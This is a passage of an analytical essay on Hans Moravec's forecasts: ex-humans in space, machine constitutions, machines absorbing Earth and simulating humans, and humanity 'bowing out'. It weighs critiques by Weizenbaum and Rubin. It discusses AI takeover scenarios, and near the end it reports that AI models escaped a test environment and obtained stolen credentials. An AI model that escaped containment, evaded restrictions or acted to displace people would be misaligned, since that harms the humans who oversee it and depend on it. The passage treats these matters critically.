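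Moravec's case for exile is also hard to reconcile with his confidence that ordinary decency would survive enhancement. If it would, there would be much less reason to banish enhanced people from Earth. He could fairly answer that he feared accidents as well as malice, and that even one bad, powerful ex-human would be too many on a small planet, whereas space has room for everyone to keep away from it. But then much of the safety he credits to decency would come from distance. The emigrants would also be unusual people. They would have agreed to give up their country, their income and their species, and some would be copies that engineers had deliberately made bolder.

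### Reputation among immortals

Moravec's second argument is that self-interest would give Exes a reason to be honest. He estimates that a human can maintain personal relationships with about two hundred people. Exes would live indefinitely and, like credit bureaus, could remember billions of individuals. A market trader who cheats a tourist may never see him again, but an Ex that cheated would have to deal for thousands of years with neighbours who knew about it. Honest Exes would also find partners for joint ventures much more easily. Running away would not help a cheat, because the news would travel at the speed of light and overtake it.

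This is a good reason to expect Exes to keep many of their agreements, and it would apply even to beings with no human ancestry. But it requires that a reputation belong to somebody. Moravec's Exes merge, divide and change their form, and he came to think that the boundaries between them would be "very fluid, and ultimately arbitrary". An Ex that had cheated its partners could divide in two, leaving all its property with one half and its bad name with the other. Its neighbours could refuse to recognise the division, but they would need rules for deciding who had inherited which debts, and somebody to apply them.

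Exes would also need to know when someone had cheated them. Moravec expected an Ex with a superior understanding of minds to give its neighbours useful information, subtly biased to win them over to its own purposes. Neighbours manipulated in this way might not realise it, and might even recommend the manipulator to others.

### Constitutions

Moravec suggested that Exes would protect themselves from their own cleverness. An Ex might divide its mind into a detailed design, which it changed often, and a constitution of general principles, which it rarely changed. He compared the two to a nation's ordinary laws and its constitution, and to a person's general knowledge and fundamental beliefs. The Ex would deliberately leave its constitution unquestioned. It could replace its body, memory and methods of reasoning many times and still follow the same basic rules.

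A constitution would help the ex-human who reduces her grief and then her guilt. If it forbids any change that makes her less able to care about others, she has to refuse the first edit or find another way to cope, and she doesn't need to foresee where a long series of edits would lead. But she would interpret the constitution with a mind she had already redesigned, and a cleverer mind is better at finding readings that suit it. Moravec also acknowledged that an Ex would occasionally alter its constitution slightly, by accident or after long study, or adopt part of someone else's.

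The proposal also assumes that a mind can be divided neatly into separate parts. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) describes an interview that Moravec gave to Dan Kagan-Kans for *New York* magazine in July 2026. According to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026), he admitted that he had made an important mistake in expecting advanced AI to consist of modules that programmers wrote for particular functions. In the neural networks behind today's language models, abilities instead develop during training, without anyone coding them individually.

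A network of that kind has no obvious place to put a constitution. A company can write down principles and train a model to follow them, but the principles and the skills are stored in the same numbers, so later training for one can disturb the other. This happened when Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and its answers about humanity changed as well. An Ex might be clever enough to find its own principles among the numbers and seal them off. Until someone shows how to do that, engineers can hope for an unquestioned constitution in such a mind but cannot simply build one in.

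### The final arbiter

Even if every Ex had a constitution and never departed from it, human decency could still disappear, because an Ex that keeps to its principles may lose to one with different principles. Moravec recognized this. He wrote that Exes would plan their own development, but that Darwinian selection would "remain the final arbiter". Constitutions that worked better would slowly become more common and the worst would die out, so constitutions would be both the DNA and the moral code of the new world.

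An invented example illustrates how little it would take. Imagine 10,000 Exes, of which 9,900 have a constitution that forbids them to take over a weaker neighbour against its will. The other 100, or 1 per cent, have no such rule. They pick up some extra matter and energy from their neighbours, so their numbers grow 2 per cent faster in each period than everyone else's. The ratio of takers to the rest is 1 to 99 at the start, and multiplies by 1.02 every period:

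- After 100 periods the takers are still only about 7 per cent of all Exes.
- After about 232 periods they are half, because 1.02 multiplied by itself 232 times is roughly 99.
- After about 464 periods they are 99 per cent, because the ratio has to grow by another factor of 99.

No Ex in this example changes its mind. If each period is a calendar year, the whole process takes about 460 years. If each period is a year of subjective experience, and Exes think as fast as Moravec once suggested, at a year per second, the process could take less than eight minutes. Growth that involves moving rocks would be much slower.

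Reputation could reverse the result. If the other Exes refuse to deal with takers, and takers lose more from the missed business than they gain by stealing, Exes that follow the rule against taking have the advantage. With the same 2 per cent difference now in their favour, takers would fall from one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand after 232 periods.

The outcome may depend on how many Exes are decent at the start. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that taking adds 3 percentage points to an Ex's growth in each period, and that a boycott by every other Ex would subtract 4. Only decent Exes join the boycott, so its effect shrinks as they become rarer. When 99 per cent are decent, takers gain 3 points but lose nearly 4, so they dwindle. When only half are decent, takers lose just 2 points, so they spread. The gain and loss are equal when 75 per cent are decent. This makes Moravec's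 point about inertia more important than it seemed, because a population that starts out decent can stay that way even if decency could never have spread from a small minority.

In his 1990 review, Penrose discussed Moravec's remarks on computer viruses that mutate. He observed that natural selection among living things had had thousands of millions of years of practice, and he found it almost inconceivable that anyone could trust a similar process among machines. Practice may be the wrong standard, since selection among animals is no kinder now than it was at the start. But Penrose's alarm at Moravec's calm was reasonable, because neither of them could predict which constitutions would win.

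### Decent to whom?

In the same essay, just before his remarks on decency, Moravec predicted that an Ex that failed to keep up would probably "be eaten", and that its neighbours would use its space, energy and useful thoughts for their own purposes. This might routinely happen to people who stayed too long on Earth before becoming ex-humans. A few might slip past and escape the solar system, like newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds. Others could agree terms with an established Ex before they left, which Moravec compared both to students meeting company recruiters and to Faust inviting bids for his soul.

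Readers disagreed about how grim this was. On the mailing list where Fehlinger posted the passages, Samantha Atkins had doubted that Moravec's Exes would lie in wait for newcomers. A reply to Fehlinger argued that the quotations did not describe an ambush, that Moravec had left room for contracts, and that people on Earth had often lived in much the same conditions. That is a fair reading, since Moravec never describes Exes hunting for sport. But it is not very reassuring, because a larger neighbour that merely found a newcomer in its way could be about as dangerous to her as one lying in wait.

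Moravec's exile bargain looks most dangerous for the cautious people who wait to see how the first emigrants get on. He offered ex-humans a payment that would buy a comfortable homestead, and it might do so for the first to leave. Those who left fifty years later would give up police protection to live among neighbours who had been improving themselves all that time.

Exes could absorb laggards and still treat one another decently, because reputation, like trade between machines on Earth, protects only those with something to offer or the power to retaliate. A newcomer from Earth has little of either, so her neighbours could absorb her the day she arrived without damaging their reputations. To argue that she would be safe, Moravec must also claim that Exes who treat the weak well will do at least as well as those who don't.

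He didn't argue for that claim, but it may be true. People sometimes refuse to do business with a man who is cruel to his dog, because they suspect he will treat them the same way if he gets the chance. Exes might judge one another by how they treated newcomers. They might also want a rule that protected laggards as insurance, since any of them could make a bad mistake and fall behind.

Both mechanisms have limits among Exes. An Ex that can inspect its neighbour's constitution does not need to guess its character from how it treats newcomers. The insurance would be worth least to the fastest-growing Exes, who have the least reason to fear falling behind. In a contest of growth, most later Exes would inherit the constitutions of these fast growers.

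## Preserving humans as memories and simulations

Moravec expected the winners of the contest in space to eventually return to Earth and absorb it and everyone living there. He was calm about this because he thought they would remember us. In *Mind Children* he had promised that "very little need be lost" when machines took over. He also complained there that although our genes usually survive death, "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". During the 1990s he worked out how much the machines could keep.

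### How Earth is absorbed

Moravec described the last stage in full in a 1997 talk in Bonn, *The Senses Have No Future*. In his account, machines on the frontier grow by seizing raw matter. Machines further in have neighbours on every side, so they can grow only by making better use of what they already have. He told Blair that the interior machines would be like white-collar workers and those at the edge like frontiersmen. A machine whose work is thinking has little use for an arm, so it turns the arm into computing parts and then makes them smaller and faster. Open warfare would be rare because, as he told Platt, fighting wastes energy and "a third entity can eat the pieces".

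The settled region gradually becomes what Moravec called a cyberspace, where nearly all matter computes and almost nothing visibly moves. Eventually the conversion to cyberspace overtakes the machines at the frontier, and the region becomes a bubble growing at nearly the speed of light.

Earth lies at the centre of the expansion and "can hardly escape". The robots defending it would be helpless against a wave that subverted the matter in their bodies. Moravec told Platt he didn't think humanity would last long under these conditions, but said the takeover would be "swift and painless" because people would not realise what was happening to them.

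The last moment might well be swift. If the wave started a light-hour away and moved at 99 per cent of the speed of light, it would arrive about 36 seconds after its first light. The period before that looks worse, because by Platt's account of the same conversation, the machines in space would already have plundered the local materials and be using all the available solar energy. If they shaded Earth, crops would fail and people would die of cold and hunger long before any wave arrived. Perhaps Moravec assumed that the machines would leave Earth its share of sunlight, but he didn't explain why they would.

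Moravec suggested that being painlessly absorbed by the bubble might not be death, since whatever it absorbed could "continue to live and grow as if nothing had happened", as a simulation inside an enormously powerful mind. He was less definite about humans, writing that "perhaps" Earth's robots would go on defending a simulated Earth with simulated humans on it, as one story among a great many.

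### What one body could hold

Moravec thought that keeping people this way would cost almost nothing. His estimates in the Bonn talk were:

- A human brain, efficiently encoded, takes less than 10¹⁵ bits.
- A person with a body and surroundings takes a thousand times as much, 10¹⁸ bits.
- A city of a million people takes 10²⁴ bits.
- The world's population takes 10²⁸ bits, which allows for ten billion people.
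- The matter of one human body could store 10⁴⁵ bits.

He took the last figure from the Bekenstein bound, a theoretical limit on the information a sphere of matter can contain, proportional to the sphere's mass times its radius. Dividing 10⁴⁵ by 10²⁸ gives 10¹⁷, so the matter in one body could in principle hold the entire human race a hundred million billion times over.

Nobody knows how to build anything close to that limit. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) had used a more cautious figure of one bit for every hundred atoms. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, so at that density it would hold 7 × 10²⁵ bits, enough for 70 million people with their surroundings. Storing the world's population would take the matter of about 140 bodies. Storage is the most secure part of his case, because even if he was too optimistic by a factor of a million, an asteroid 200 metres across would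 be enough.

However, his comparison sets a physical maximum for storage against an efficient encoding of a person. According to the Wikipedia article *Bekenstein bound*, a perfect re-creation of an average brain, down to the quantum level, could take up to 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. At that precision, the matter of one body would hold fewer than 400 brains. Preserving a person probably doesn't require nearly that much detail, but somebody has to decide what to leave out. Moravec told Platt, with some amusement, that the machines could use data compression to remove "the redundant stuff that isn't important". A mind storing ten billion people might treat a man's stammer, or his grief for a dog, as redundant.

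### Why they would bother

Moravec told Platt that robots were "much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are". He is right about ability, since children have no means of resurrecting anyone. But the robots would also need a reason to do it, and the fact that it would take few resources only removes an objection.

The reason Moravec gave was curiosity. "We are their past," he said, and they would be interested in us as we are interested in the origins of life on Earth. In *After Life*, he gave a more practical reason. He wanted to record the thoughts and skills of humans, dolphins, elephants and other large-brained animals, and at least the DNA of the simplest organisms, so that our successors could build on the knowledge accumulated across the whole biosphere.

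He also argued that a very faint interest in the human past would be enough to preserve it. He calculated that the matter of the solar system could store at most 10⁸⁶ bits. If a mind of that size devoted one part in 10⁵⁰ of its capacity to the human past, it would have 10³⁶ bits for the task, enough for a hundred million copies of the world's population. Using so little capacity would hardly put the mind at a competitive disadvantage.

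The calculation works for any interest above zero, but Moravec still has to show that machines would have some. Competition wouldn't create it, because minds in his cyberspace have to earn their computing time, and ten billion people who earn nothing would need a patron. The practical reason for preserving people doesn't guarantee one, because a machine could keep what is useful and discard the rest. For example, it could record what dolphins had learned about ocean currents without preserving any dolphins.

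The machines might scan anyone still alive when they reached Earth, but recreating people who had already died would require evidence about them as well as a machine willing to do it. Moravec expected minds "somewhere intermediate between Sherlock Holmes and God" to work out the past in microscopic detail from the traces it had left. But a medieval peasant may have left only some bones and a line in a tax roll. Much of the other information about her left Earth as light and heat, and machines spreading through space more slowly than light will never catch up with it.

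The machines could not solve this problem by simulating every peasant she might have been. 10¹⁵ bits can describe 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ different minds, a number with about 300 trillion digits. That is far more minds than the 10¹²² bits Moravec gave as the limit for the entire visible universe. The machines would have to invent most of her, and although the invented peasant might have a good life, this would not bring back the real one. Moravec acknowledged that many of the machines' re-creations would be fiction.

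### Curiosity and kindness

Moravec's own comparisons suggest that the superminds' curiosity about humans might do humans little good. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he wrote that the superminds' concerns would be to ours as ours are to those of bacteria. He added that people do occasionally think about bacteria, even about particular ones under a particular microscope. Yet microbiologists kill bacteria by the million, even though they are probably fonder of them than anyone else is.

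Curious minds would also choose what to replay. Moravec wrote that some of their re-creations would be accurate and others "artistically enhanced". The minds might favor disasters, just as human historians have written far more about the Black Death than about the quiet decades before it. If a simulation of the plague were detailed enough to contain living people, they would die again, and Moravec expected the minds to replay our entire history astronomically many times.

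In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, Moravec (1998) made an argument that machines could use to excuse simulating human suffering. He argued that someone who creates a realistic simulation of people in agony is "not necessarily more wicked" than a novelist whose characters are unhappy, because the suffering already exists in an abstract realm of possible worlds and the author of the simulation is merely looking on. He admitted that the moral implications seemed scary, and he kept two reasons for restraint. Watching cruelty might warp the viewer, and tortured minds might escape and cause trouble. Neither reason would do much to protect simulated people who couldn't escape and whose suffering didn't affect the viewer, so a machine that had learned its ethics from this essay would have little reason to leave the plague out of its simulation.

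### What a living person wants

Kind machines might still fail to give people what they want, even if a copy of a person would be the same person, a question Moravec and Penrose had disputed over the brain operation. If a woman died at sixty, a month before her daughter's wedding, a faithful replay would give her the same sixty years, and she would miss the wedding again. The machines could let her live on and attend, but they would then be inventing a new life for her instead of preserving the old one. She might enjoy it, but her daughter in the original world would still have married without her.

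Moravec's offer is best for those who are alive when the bubble arrives, because mother and daughter could go into the simulation together and carry on without knowing that anything had happened. But they would depend entirely on the mind that contained them and could not bargain with it or leave, whereas people in his plan for Earth had votes, a pension and laws built into the companies that supported them.

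Their memories might not stay together either. In *After Life*, minds trade memories so freely that each eventually holds mostly other people's, and ideas of life, death and identity "lose their present meaning". Moravec saw this as a superior form of communication. But a thousand minds could hold the woman's memory of her wedding without any of them being her, so she could be gone even if very little of her experience was lost.

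### As real as ours

Moravec's main reply was that a simulated life is as real to the person living it as ours is to us. He supported this with a story in *Existence as Ascription* (Moravec, 1999). An experimenter builds a computer containing a conscious AI and its virtual world, and a translating box that lets him talk to the AI. He is killed on his way home, and the box is destroyed with him. The computer keeps running, and nobody suspects what is inside. Years later someone finds his notes, builds another box and plugs it in, and the AI describes at length its life in the meantime. Moravec concluded that the AI had existed throughout because it had been observing itself.

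He began by assuming that a suitably designed computer can have experiences. Searle would reject that assumption, but for anyone who accepts it, the story is a persuasive reply to people who think a simulated life would be counterfeit. The woman who missed the wedding has a different complaint. She can agree that simulated people are real and still want to be at her daughter's actual wedding.

Moravec's general theory went much further, and it damages his case for preservation. He accepted that anything, like Putnam's rock, could count as a simulation under some interpretation. Even a clock could simulate your life, given a table that matched each tick to the next moment of it. He concluded that the machinery is unnecessary, and that every possible world with conscious inhabitants is as real to them as ours is to us.

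If that is right, nobody needs the machines to remember them. The woman's life exists among the possible worlds whether our successors replay it, forget it or are never built. Moravec could offer the same comfort to people about to die in an asteroid impact. And if a simulator only observes suffering that exists anyway, the same is true of happiness, so running a pleasant simulation benefits nobody.

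He also replied that we are probably simulations already. If the machines replayed this moment a million times, only one of its 1,000,001 occurrences would be the original, so you would be very unlikely to be in that one. Moravec told Platt that the chance of things being as they seem was "essentially negligible". If he is right, people who dread becoming simulations almost certainly are simulations already. But the argument assumes that the machines exist and care enough to replay us, which is the point in dispute. It also casts doubt on his figure of 10⁴⁵ bits, because if this moment is a complete fabrication, as he thought most likely, the physics behind that figure may be fabricated too.

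### Evidence and resurrection

Evidence could weaken several parts of this account. Neuroscientists might find that representing a brain takes far more than 10¹⁵ bits, or physicists might show that the traces of past lives are too scattered to recover. Whether earlier machines kept records of people that they had no use for would give some indication of whether later machines would do so.

Astronomical evidence has weakened a grander version of the idea. The cosmologists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, whom Moravec discussed in 1998, expected the universe to stop expanding and collapse. A mind filling it would think faster as the collapse heated it, doing more computing in each successive half of the remaining time than in the half before. Because the remaining time can be halved forever, the mind could think endlessly in a finite time and re-create every detail of the past. Moravec called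 this consistent with his own cosmology. But in the year *Robot* appeared, astronomers reported that the expansion was speeding up, which makes a collapse much less likely, though Moravec's own bubble doesn't depend on one.

Other parts cannot be tested. No observation could show that a simulated life is unreal to the person living it, or that we are not in a simulation now, and Moravec conceded that there is no way to tell. He also suggested in 1998 that death never ends anyone's consciousness, because each of us will always find ourselves in some possible world where we still exist. He said we might wake in the minds of "superintelligent successors" or in something more like a dream, and called it "a leap in the dark".

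Moravec recognised that his ideas resembled religious ones. He had grown up Catholic and rebelled as a teenager, and by 1995 he was married to a biblical scholar. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he refers to the "mind (some would say soul)" of the patient undergoing the brain operation. He told Platt that he had become a little less hard-core in his atheism, and that his ideas about resurrection were in some ways close to those of early theologians and the Greek thought they drew on.

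The comparison with resurrection holds up quite well. Augustine worried about how God would restore a man eaten by cannibals, since two people would have a claim to the same flesh. Moravec avoids that puzzle because he thinks a person is a pattern and doesn't need the original flesh, but he faces a similar one about scattered information. Augustine could answer that God is all-powerful, but Moravec can't say the same of his machines, which are extremely intelligent but still limited. Augustine also believed that God loved the people he would raise. Moravec told Platt only that the machines would be "interested", though Platt described the vision as an intelligence that would "love humanity enough to re-create it".

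## Accepting the displacement of biological humans

The prospect of being remembered was only one of Moravec's reasons for calm, and probably not the main one. He wrote in *Mind Children*, in a passage the news site Infobae reprints in Spanish, that people would benefit for a while from the machines' labour. Sooner or later, though, the machines would leave to seek their own fortunes, as natural children do, and we, their aged parents, would silently fade away.

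Nobody in that scene does anything wrong, since the children leave home as they should and the parents fade because they are old. Ten years later, in his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec asked more of the parents. He wrote that it "behooves us" to give the machines every advantage and "to bow out when we can no longer contribute". Bowing out, unlike fading away, is a deliberate act, and "behooves" makes it a duty.

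Moravec didn't say what we would have to contribute to. If he meant work, we would stop being able to contribute around 2040, when he expected robots to do every job better than people. Few families judge their relatives by the work they can do. A grandmother with dementia may do nothing that anyone would pay for, but her grandchildren would be appalled at the suggestion that she ought to bow out. Perhaps Moravec only meant that we should retire, since he next says that we can probably arrange a comfortable retirement. But he has us enjoying it "before we fade away", so he still expected us to disappear eventually.

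Moravec was more than resigned to humans being displaced. According to Infobae, he said while promoting *Robot* that the most exalted role he could imagine for humanity was producing artificial offspring who surpass us as far as possible.

### The boulder and the shop

In the 1995 interview, Platt asked about people who don't want any of this. Moravec had just compared himself and people like him to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder" and said that progress "is inflicted on people", as natural evolution is. Those who disliked it would get used to it, he said, and should enjoy the wealth. He then said he was only suggesting "that we give people a choice". They would decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot, and later whether to upgrade to each cleverer model.

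The two views are hard to reconcile. If nobody can stop the boulder, customers who choose between robots are not choosing whether humans are displaced. But if customers can stop it by refusing to buy, then nobody is forcing progress on them, and people who encourage them to buy share responsibility for what follows.

One can partly reconcile the two, because people may freely make purchases that add up to something none of them chose. Imagine, with invented numbers, a town of 1,000 households. A robot is worth 5 to the household that buys it, but each robot also makes every household in town worse off by 0.01, perhaps by taking away work. A household that buys a robot gains 5 and loses only 0.01 from its own robot, so every household buys one. Each household then gains 5 but loses 10 from the 1,000 robots, which leaves it worse off than if there were no robots. A household that refused to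 buy would be worse off still, because it would lose almost 10 and gain nothing.

So Moravec can consistently say that people will choose the robots and that no customer can stop the process. But he can't then treat the purchases as consent to the result, because the customers in his account are buying clean floors and good company, not displacement. The households in the example would do better to vote for a limit on robots. Moravec knew that voting can achieve things that shopping can't, since the pension he described depended on voters taxing the robot companies. An electorate strong enough to tax those companies could probably also slow the process down.

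Moravec could reply that a town with a limit would lose business to the next town, just as a tribe with high taxes would drive companies away. A limit would then be hard to keep and might require an agreement between many countries. But governments sometimes reach such agreements, so the difficulty doesn't show that displacement is inevitable.

Moravec also told Platt that reversing the evolution of technology would be a disaster, because "most of us would starve". He was probably right, but that is only a reason to keep the technology we have. A country can keep its tractors and still decline to build machines that would replace humans.

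Moravec's record on social trends is another reason to doubt the boulder metaphor. He said that unemployment in Europe was up to around 15 per cent and that "essentially this will never reverse". In recent years the European Union's rate has been about 6 per cent. He had decades of fairly steady data for extrapolating the price of computing, but nothing comparable for labour markets or politics.

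Moravec also did not act as if pushing were useless. Near the end of the interview, he said that pushing things "in the direction of expanded possibilities" seemed by far the most productive use of his time. He may have thought that people could speed the boulder up but not slow it down, though he gave Platt no reason to believe that.

### The same old soap opera

Moravec welcomed the change as well as thinking it unavoidable. He asked Platt whether we really want "more millennia of the same old human soap opera". He said that people had surely played out most of the interesting scenarios in human relationships already, and that there would be far more interesting stories after us.

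Moravec judged human life as a viewer would, but most people don't live for a viewer's benefit. Someone who had watched ten thousand marriages might well find the next one dull, though the couple would not. A girl who falls in love at seventeen isn't repeating anything, even though billions of people have fallen in love before her.

The complaint that human history is repetitive also fits badly with Moravec's prediction, in the same interview, that the machines would re-create us any number of times. If minds far greater than ours would find that history worth rerunning, its repetitiveness is a strange reason for humans to stop living it.

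Moravec had a more serious complaint about the mismatch between our "Stone Age brain" and life in cities of millions. He proposed that we change ourselves and also build robot children "properly suited for the new conditions". Changing ourselves might help people who are unhappy with modern life, but building robots wouldn't, just as parents don't help a daughter who is miserable at school by having another child who likes it.

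Moravec's other reason was survival. He argued that the climate might shift, the sun might become unstable, or a large comet might hit the Earth, and that sooner or later something would come along "that we cannot deal with". Beings that don't need air and have spread across many worlds would survive disasters that could kill everyone here. This is a good argument for leaving the planet eventually, but a much weaker one for displacement in the middle of this century. Impacts like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs come roughly once in a hundred million years, and the sun will probably leave Earth habitable for hundreds of millions more, so people have time to look for ways to survive without giving up their place.

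### How far the parent analogy holds

When Platt described the outcome as our demise, Moravec said he didn't see it that way. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us", and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children "spells the extinction of the previous generation of adults".

The comparison is partly right. Most parents don't think it a calamity that their children will outlive them, know more than they do and hold opinions they find baffling. Parenthood also doesn't require shared genes. Treatment for testicular cancer at about thirty left Moravec unable to father children, and he became stepfather to his wife's two. Platt asked whether Moravec's love of robots was a displaced wish for children of his own. Moravec said the obsession had started long before the cancer, and he had in fact built a tin-can robot at ten. His medical history is no reason to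 dismiss the argument.

However, parents usually die because they grow old, after sharing the world with their children for decades, whereas Moravec's robots displace people by outcompeting them. A mother would feel very differently about a son whose growing up killed her. Humanity also doesn't grow old as a person does, because it always includes newborn babies and can go on for as long as enough people have children. The phrase "aged parents" makes the end of humanity sound as natural as the death of a woman of ninety, when it would require something to kill people or stop them having children.

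The analogy also leaves out humans who are still young. Moravec describes ageing parents and their grown-up machine children, but a girl who is ten in 2040 fits neither role. She hasn't built any robots, and she may want children herself. Hanson's definition makes AIs literally our descendants, but she is a descendant too. Her position is closer to that of a younger daughter whose father leaves everything to his brilliant eldest son and lets him put her out of the house. The fact that children always replace their parents would be a poor defence of what the father did.

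Finally, a species continues because its children replace those who die. If machines replace humans instead, and eventually no more humans are born, the species goes extinct in the ordinary sense of the word. Moravec could answer that culture is what matters about humanity, and that the machines would carry it on. But calling the machines children doesn't show that they would keep the parts of culture people care about, so he would need other evidence for that.

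Arthur C. Clarke had accepted much the same prospect without describing the machines as our children. According to TechRadar's *We should regard it as a privilege to be stepping stones* (2026), Clarke told the BBC in 1964 that machines would eventually out-think their makers. He said that we had superseded the Neanderthals and that "we presume we're an improvement", and he thought we should regard it as a privilege to be stepping stones to higher things.

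Clarke's comparison with the Neanderthals fits displacement better than Moravec's comparison with children, because it involves one kind of being replacing another. It is also much less comforting, since even if we are an improvement on the Neanderthals, as we presume, they did not benefit. Moravec makes a similar event easier to accept by describing the newcomer as our child.

### "As dangerous as Mein Kampf"

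Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, also found the displacement of biological humans hard to accept. Platt reports that Weizenbaum complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. By then he had been attacking AI researchers' claims for years. *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanies an interview with him, describes his 1976 book on computers and reason and his warnings about computer science's close ties to the military.

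Weizenbaum and Moravec once debated in Germany. In his 2026 interview with Kagan-Kans for *New York* magazine, Moravec recalled that Weizenbaum argued they were basically discussing the genocide of biological humanity, and that the audience clearly sided with Weizenbaum. Moravec's reaction was that no species lasts forever. Infobae reports that he said this to Weizenbaum, whereas the Chinese site Huxiu reports that he only thought it.

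The comparison with Hitler is unfair to Moravec's intentions, since he hated nobody and wanted to give everyone on Earth a pension. But Weizenbaum, whose family fled Nazi Germany when he was a boy, had good reason to worry about the form of the argument. People who believe that a population's time is over, and that something superior should naturally replace it, will probably do less to protect that population, even if they hate no one.

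Weizenbaum objected to helping humanity end. He hadn't claimed that it would last forever, so the fact that no species does is not an answer to him. We don't excuse a murderer because his victim would have died eventually, or tell doctors to stop treating people for that reason. Moravec himself has myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. He told Kagan-Kans that he had been reading about the last illness of the banker J. P. Morgan and had concluded that Morgan probably had the same disease, at a time when nobody could treat it. Moravec's treatment keeps him stable, and it is worth having even though he will die one day.

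Platt also quotes the book reviewer Poovan Murugesan, who called Moravec "a loose cannon of fast ideas" and accused him of "irresponsible optimism". Optimism is irresponsible mainly when other people will suffer if it proves wrong. Sceptics warned of huge economic dislocation that would leave many people permanently unemployable and without a sense of purpose. According to Platt, Moravec was aware of this but saw no way to prevent it. He also thought his projection was at least 50 per cent likely to come true. Murugesan's charge seems fair in that Moravec never suggested holding the robots back until the pension was in place. It is less fair to his plans for built-in law, since he readily agreed that the system was unstable.

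### Prey or parents

The political scientist Charles Rubin made the most developed case against Moravec in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a 2003 article in The New Atlantis. He called Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others who both predicted and advocated the end of biological humanity "extinctionists". Rubin asked whether the future they promised would be good, and for whom. He didn't try to show that their machines were impossible, because he thought neither side could know.

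Rubin doubts that we would be there to enjoy it. He quotes a passage in which Moravec admits that moving a mind into a machine is only a "temporary defense" against death, because the transferred mind has to replace parts of itself to keep up with its competitors. "We must die bit by bit", Moravec writes, until each of us is a completely changed being whose old memories are, at best, in "a dusty archive", and Rubin asks who this "we" is.

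Moravec could say that by "we" he means a line of descent, as in "we came down from the trees." That use is reasonable, but an individual who hoped to live forever would get only a successor and a place in the archive. Moravec seems to have understood this, because he says in the same passage that the main benefit of mind transfer is to "temporarily coddle" the sentimentality of individual humans.

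Rubin also considered the hope that something human would persist in the machines, as some people think a reptile's brain persists in ours. He answered that biological evolution keeps old parts because it builds haphazardly on whatever is there, whereas machines that design themselves would decide what to keep. He added that people who describe human life as a collection of defects give the machines little reason to keep much of it.

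Rubin found the parent analogy unlikely on evolutionary grounds. He asked why "prey" wasn't a more likely label than "parent" for an older competitor that had lost. This goes a little further than his own argument allows. Elsewhere in the essay he says that every motive we can imagine, including love and curiosity, is a human one, so we can't predict how the machines would treat us. If so, we can't predict that they would hunt us either. But Rubin's objection holds without that prediction, because Moravec has no grounds for expecting the machines to behave like grateful children, and indifference could be just as deadly.

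His strongest argument was about evolution. The theory explains why species come and go, but it doesn't imply that we have "any obligation to commit suicide", or that we should maximise intelligence at the expense of everything else we are. The history of life therefore gives us no duty to make way for machines. This doesn't fully refute Moravec, who based the duty on what parents owe to their children, but his argument depends on an analogy between robots and children that doesn't justify such a duty.

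Rubin suspected that the extinctionists were describing, at best, a world that people like themselves would enjoy. He quotes Moravec as resenting his own "very insistent drives", which took enormous effort to satisfy and never left him in peace. Rubin contrasts this with a Jewish story about a pious carter who dies, is offered whatever he wants in the world to come, and asks to go on being a carter. It would be odd to tell this man that his story is over. Moravec was entitled to want a different life for himself, but he needed some further reason to want it for the carter.

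### Moravec at seventy-seven

For many years after *Robot*, Moravec declined to discuss any of this in public. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026) became keen to interview him after writing *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on how far greater computing power might take neural networks, but could not reach him. Kagan-Kans reached him in April 2026, largely because Moravec's wife was willing to answer the phone.

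He found Moravec in a retirement community in Pennsylvania, where Moravec spends most of the day in a reclining chair with a large iPad. Moravec described himself as a spectator. He chats with ChatGPT about nuclear power and starship designs, and he thinks his forecast is more or less on track and will come true before long. According to Huxiu, he also owns a robot vacuum that he considers the first to do what he expected of such machines in the 1980s.

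However, he had not expected neural networks to prove him right. Geoffrey Hinton was developing them in the 1980s along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon, and Moravec thought Hinton was copying the outward form of the brain without understanding it. He compared the work to a cargo cult, in which people build a bamboo control tower and wait for aeroplanes to land. Moravec had made a similar bet himself, that enough computing power would matter more than a complete theory of intelligence, and he was surprised that it succeeded through neural networks.

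The surprise matters because, by Huxiu's account, Moravec had believed that people would decide every nuance of the machines' motives and write them into the program. People can't do this with networks that grow their abilities from data. Moravec told Kagan-Kans that the way they get round restrictions already showed that restricting them would not work very well. He said that we would have to make way for them in any case, and that they would go their own way. Infobae sets this remark beside OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, found a weakness in a network and obtained stolen credentials.

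If he is right, the safeguards he designed in the 1990s are weak. A neural network has no separate module to hold built-in laws, which is also the problem with an Ex's constitution. Trainers can still reward lawful behaviour and penalise unlawful behaviour, but only when they notice it.

The police and anti-trust clauses were part of the same built-in law, so they are no longer built into the machines either. Governments could still break up large companies from outside, as they do now, and companies could promise to act together against a rogue. The pension and the human monopoly on voting have survived better, because a state can tax a company whatever software it runs. But without built-in law, tax inspectors would have to collect the money by ordinary means from companies much more intelligent than they are.

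Moravec did not become more worried when he lost his main safeguards, the laws and modules. His calm therefore seems to have depended less on them than on his view that species come to an end and leave successors.

There are other explanations. He is old and ill, and may think there is nothing left for him to do about it. He also spoke with some embarrassment about his younger self's enthusiasm, and said he used to get a bit manic now and then. But selfishness is not a good explanation, because he was not planning to escape while everyone else faded away. He said that even in the 1990s he had not expected to live long enough to move his own mind into a machine, and that he no longer wants to, because it sounds uncomfortable and rather painful. That makes his attitude easier to respect, although accepting the end for himself at seventy-seven is not the same as accepting it for a young child.

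Moravec also didn't assume that the robots would be kind to humans. According to Huxiu, his picture of a peaceful handover included the possibility of an Oedipal conflict, in which robots that had evolved in space returned and destroyed their remaining biological ancestors. He didn't look forward to this, but it didn't seem to trouble him much. In the Greek story, Oedipus kills his father without knowing who he is, so their kinship doesn't protect the father.

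### Heirs in Silicon Valley

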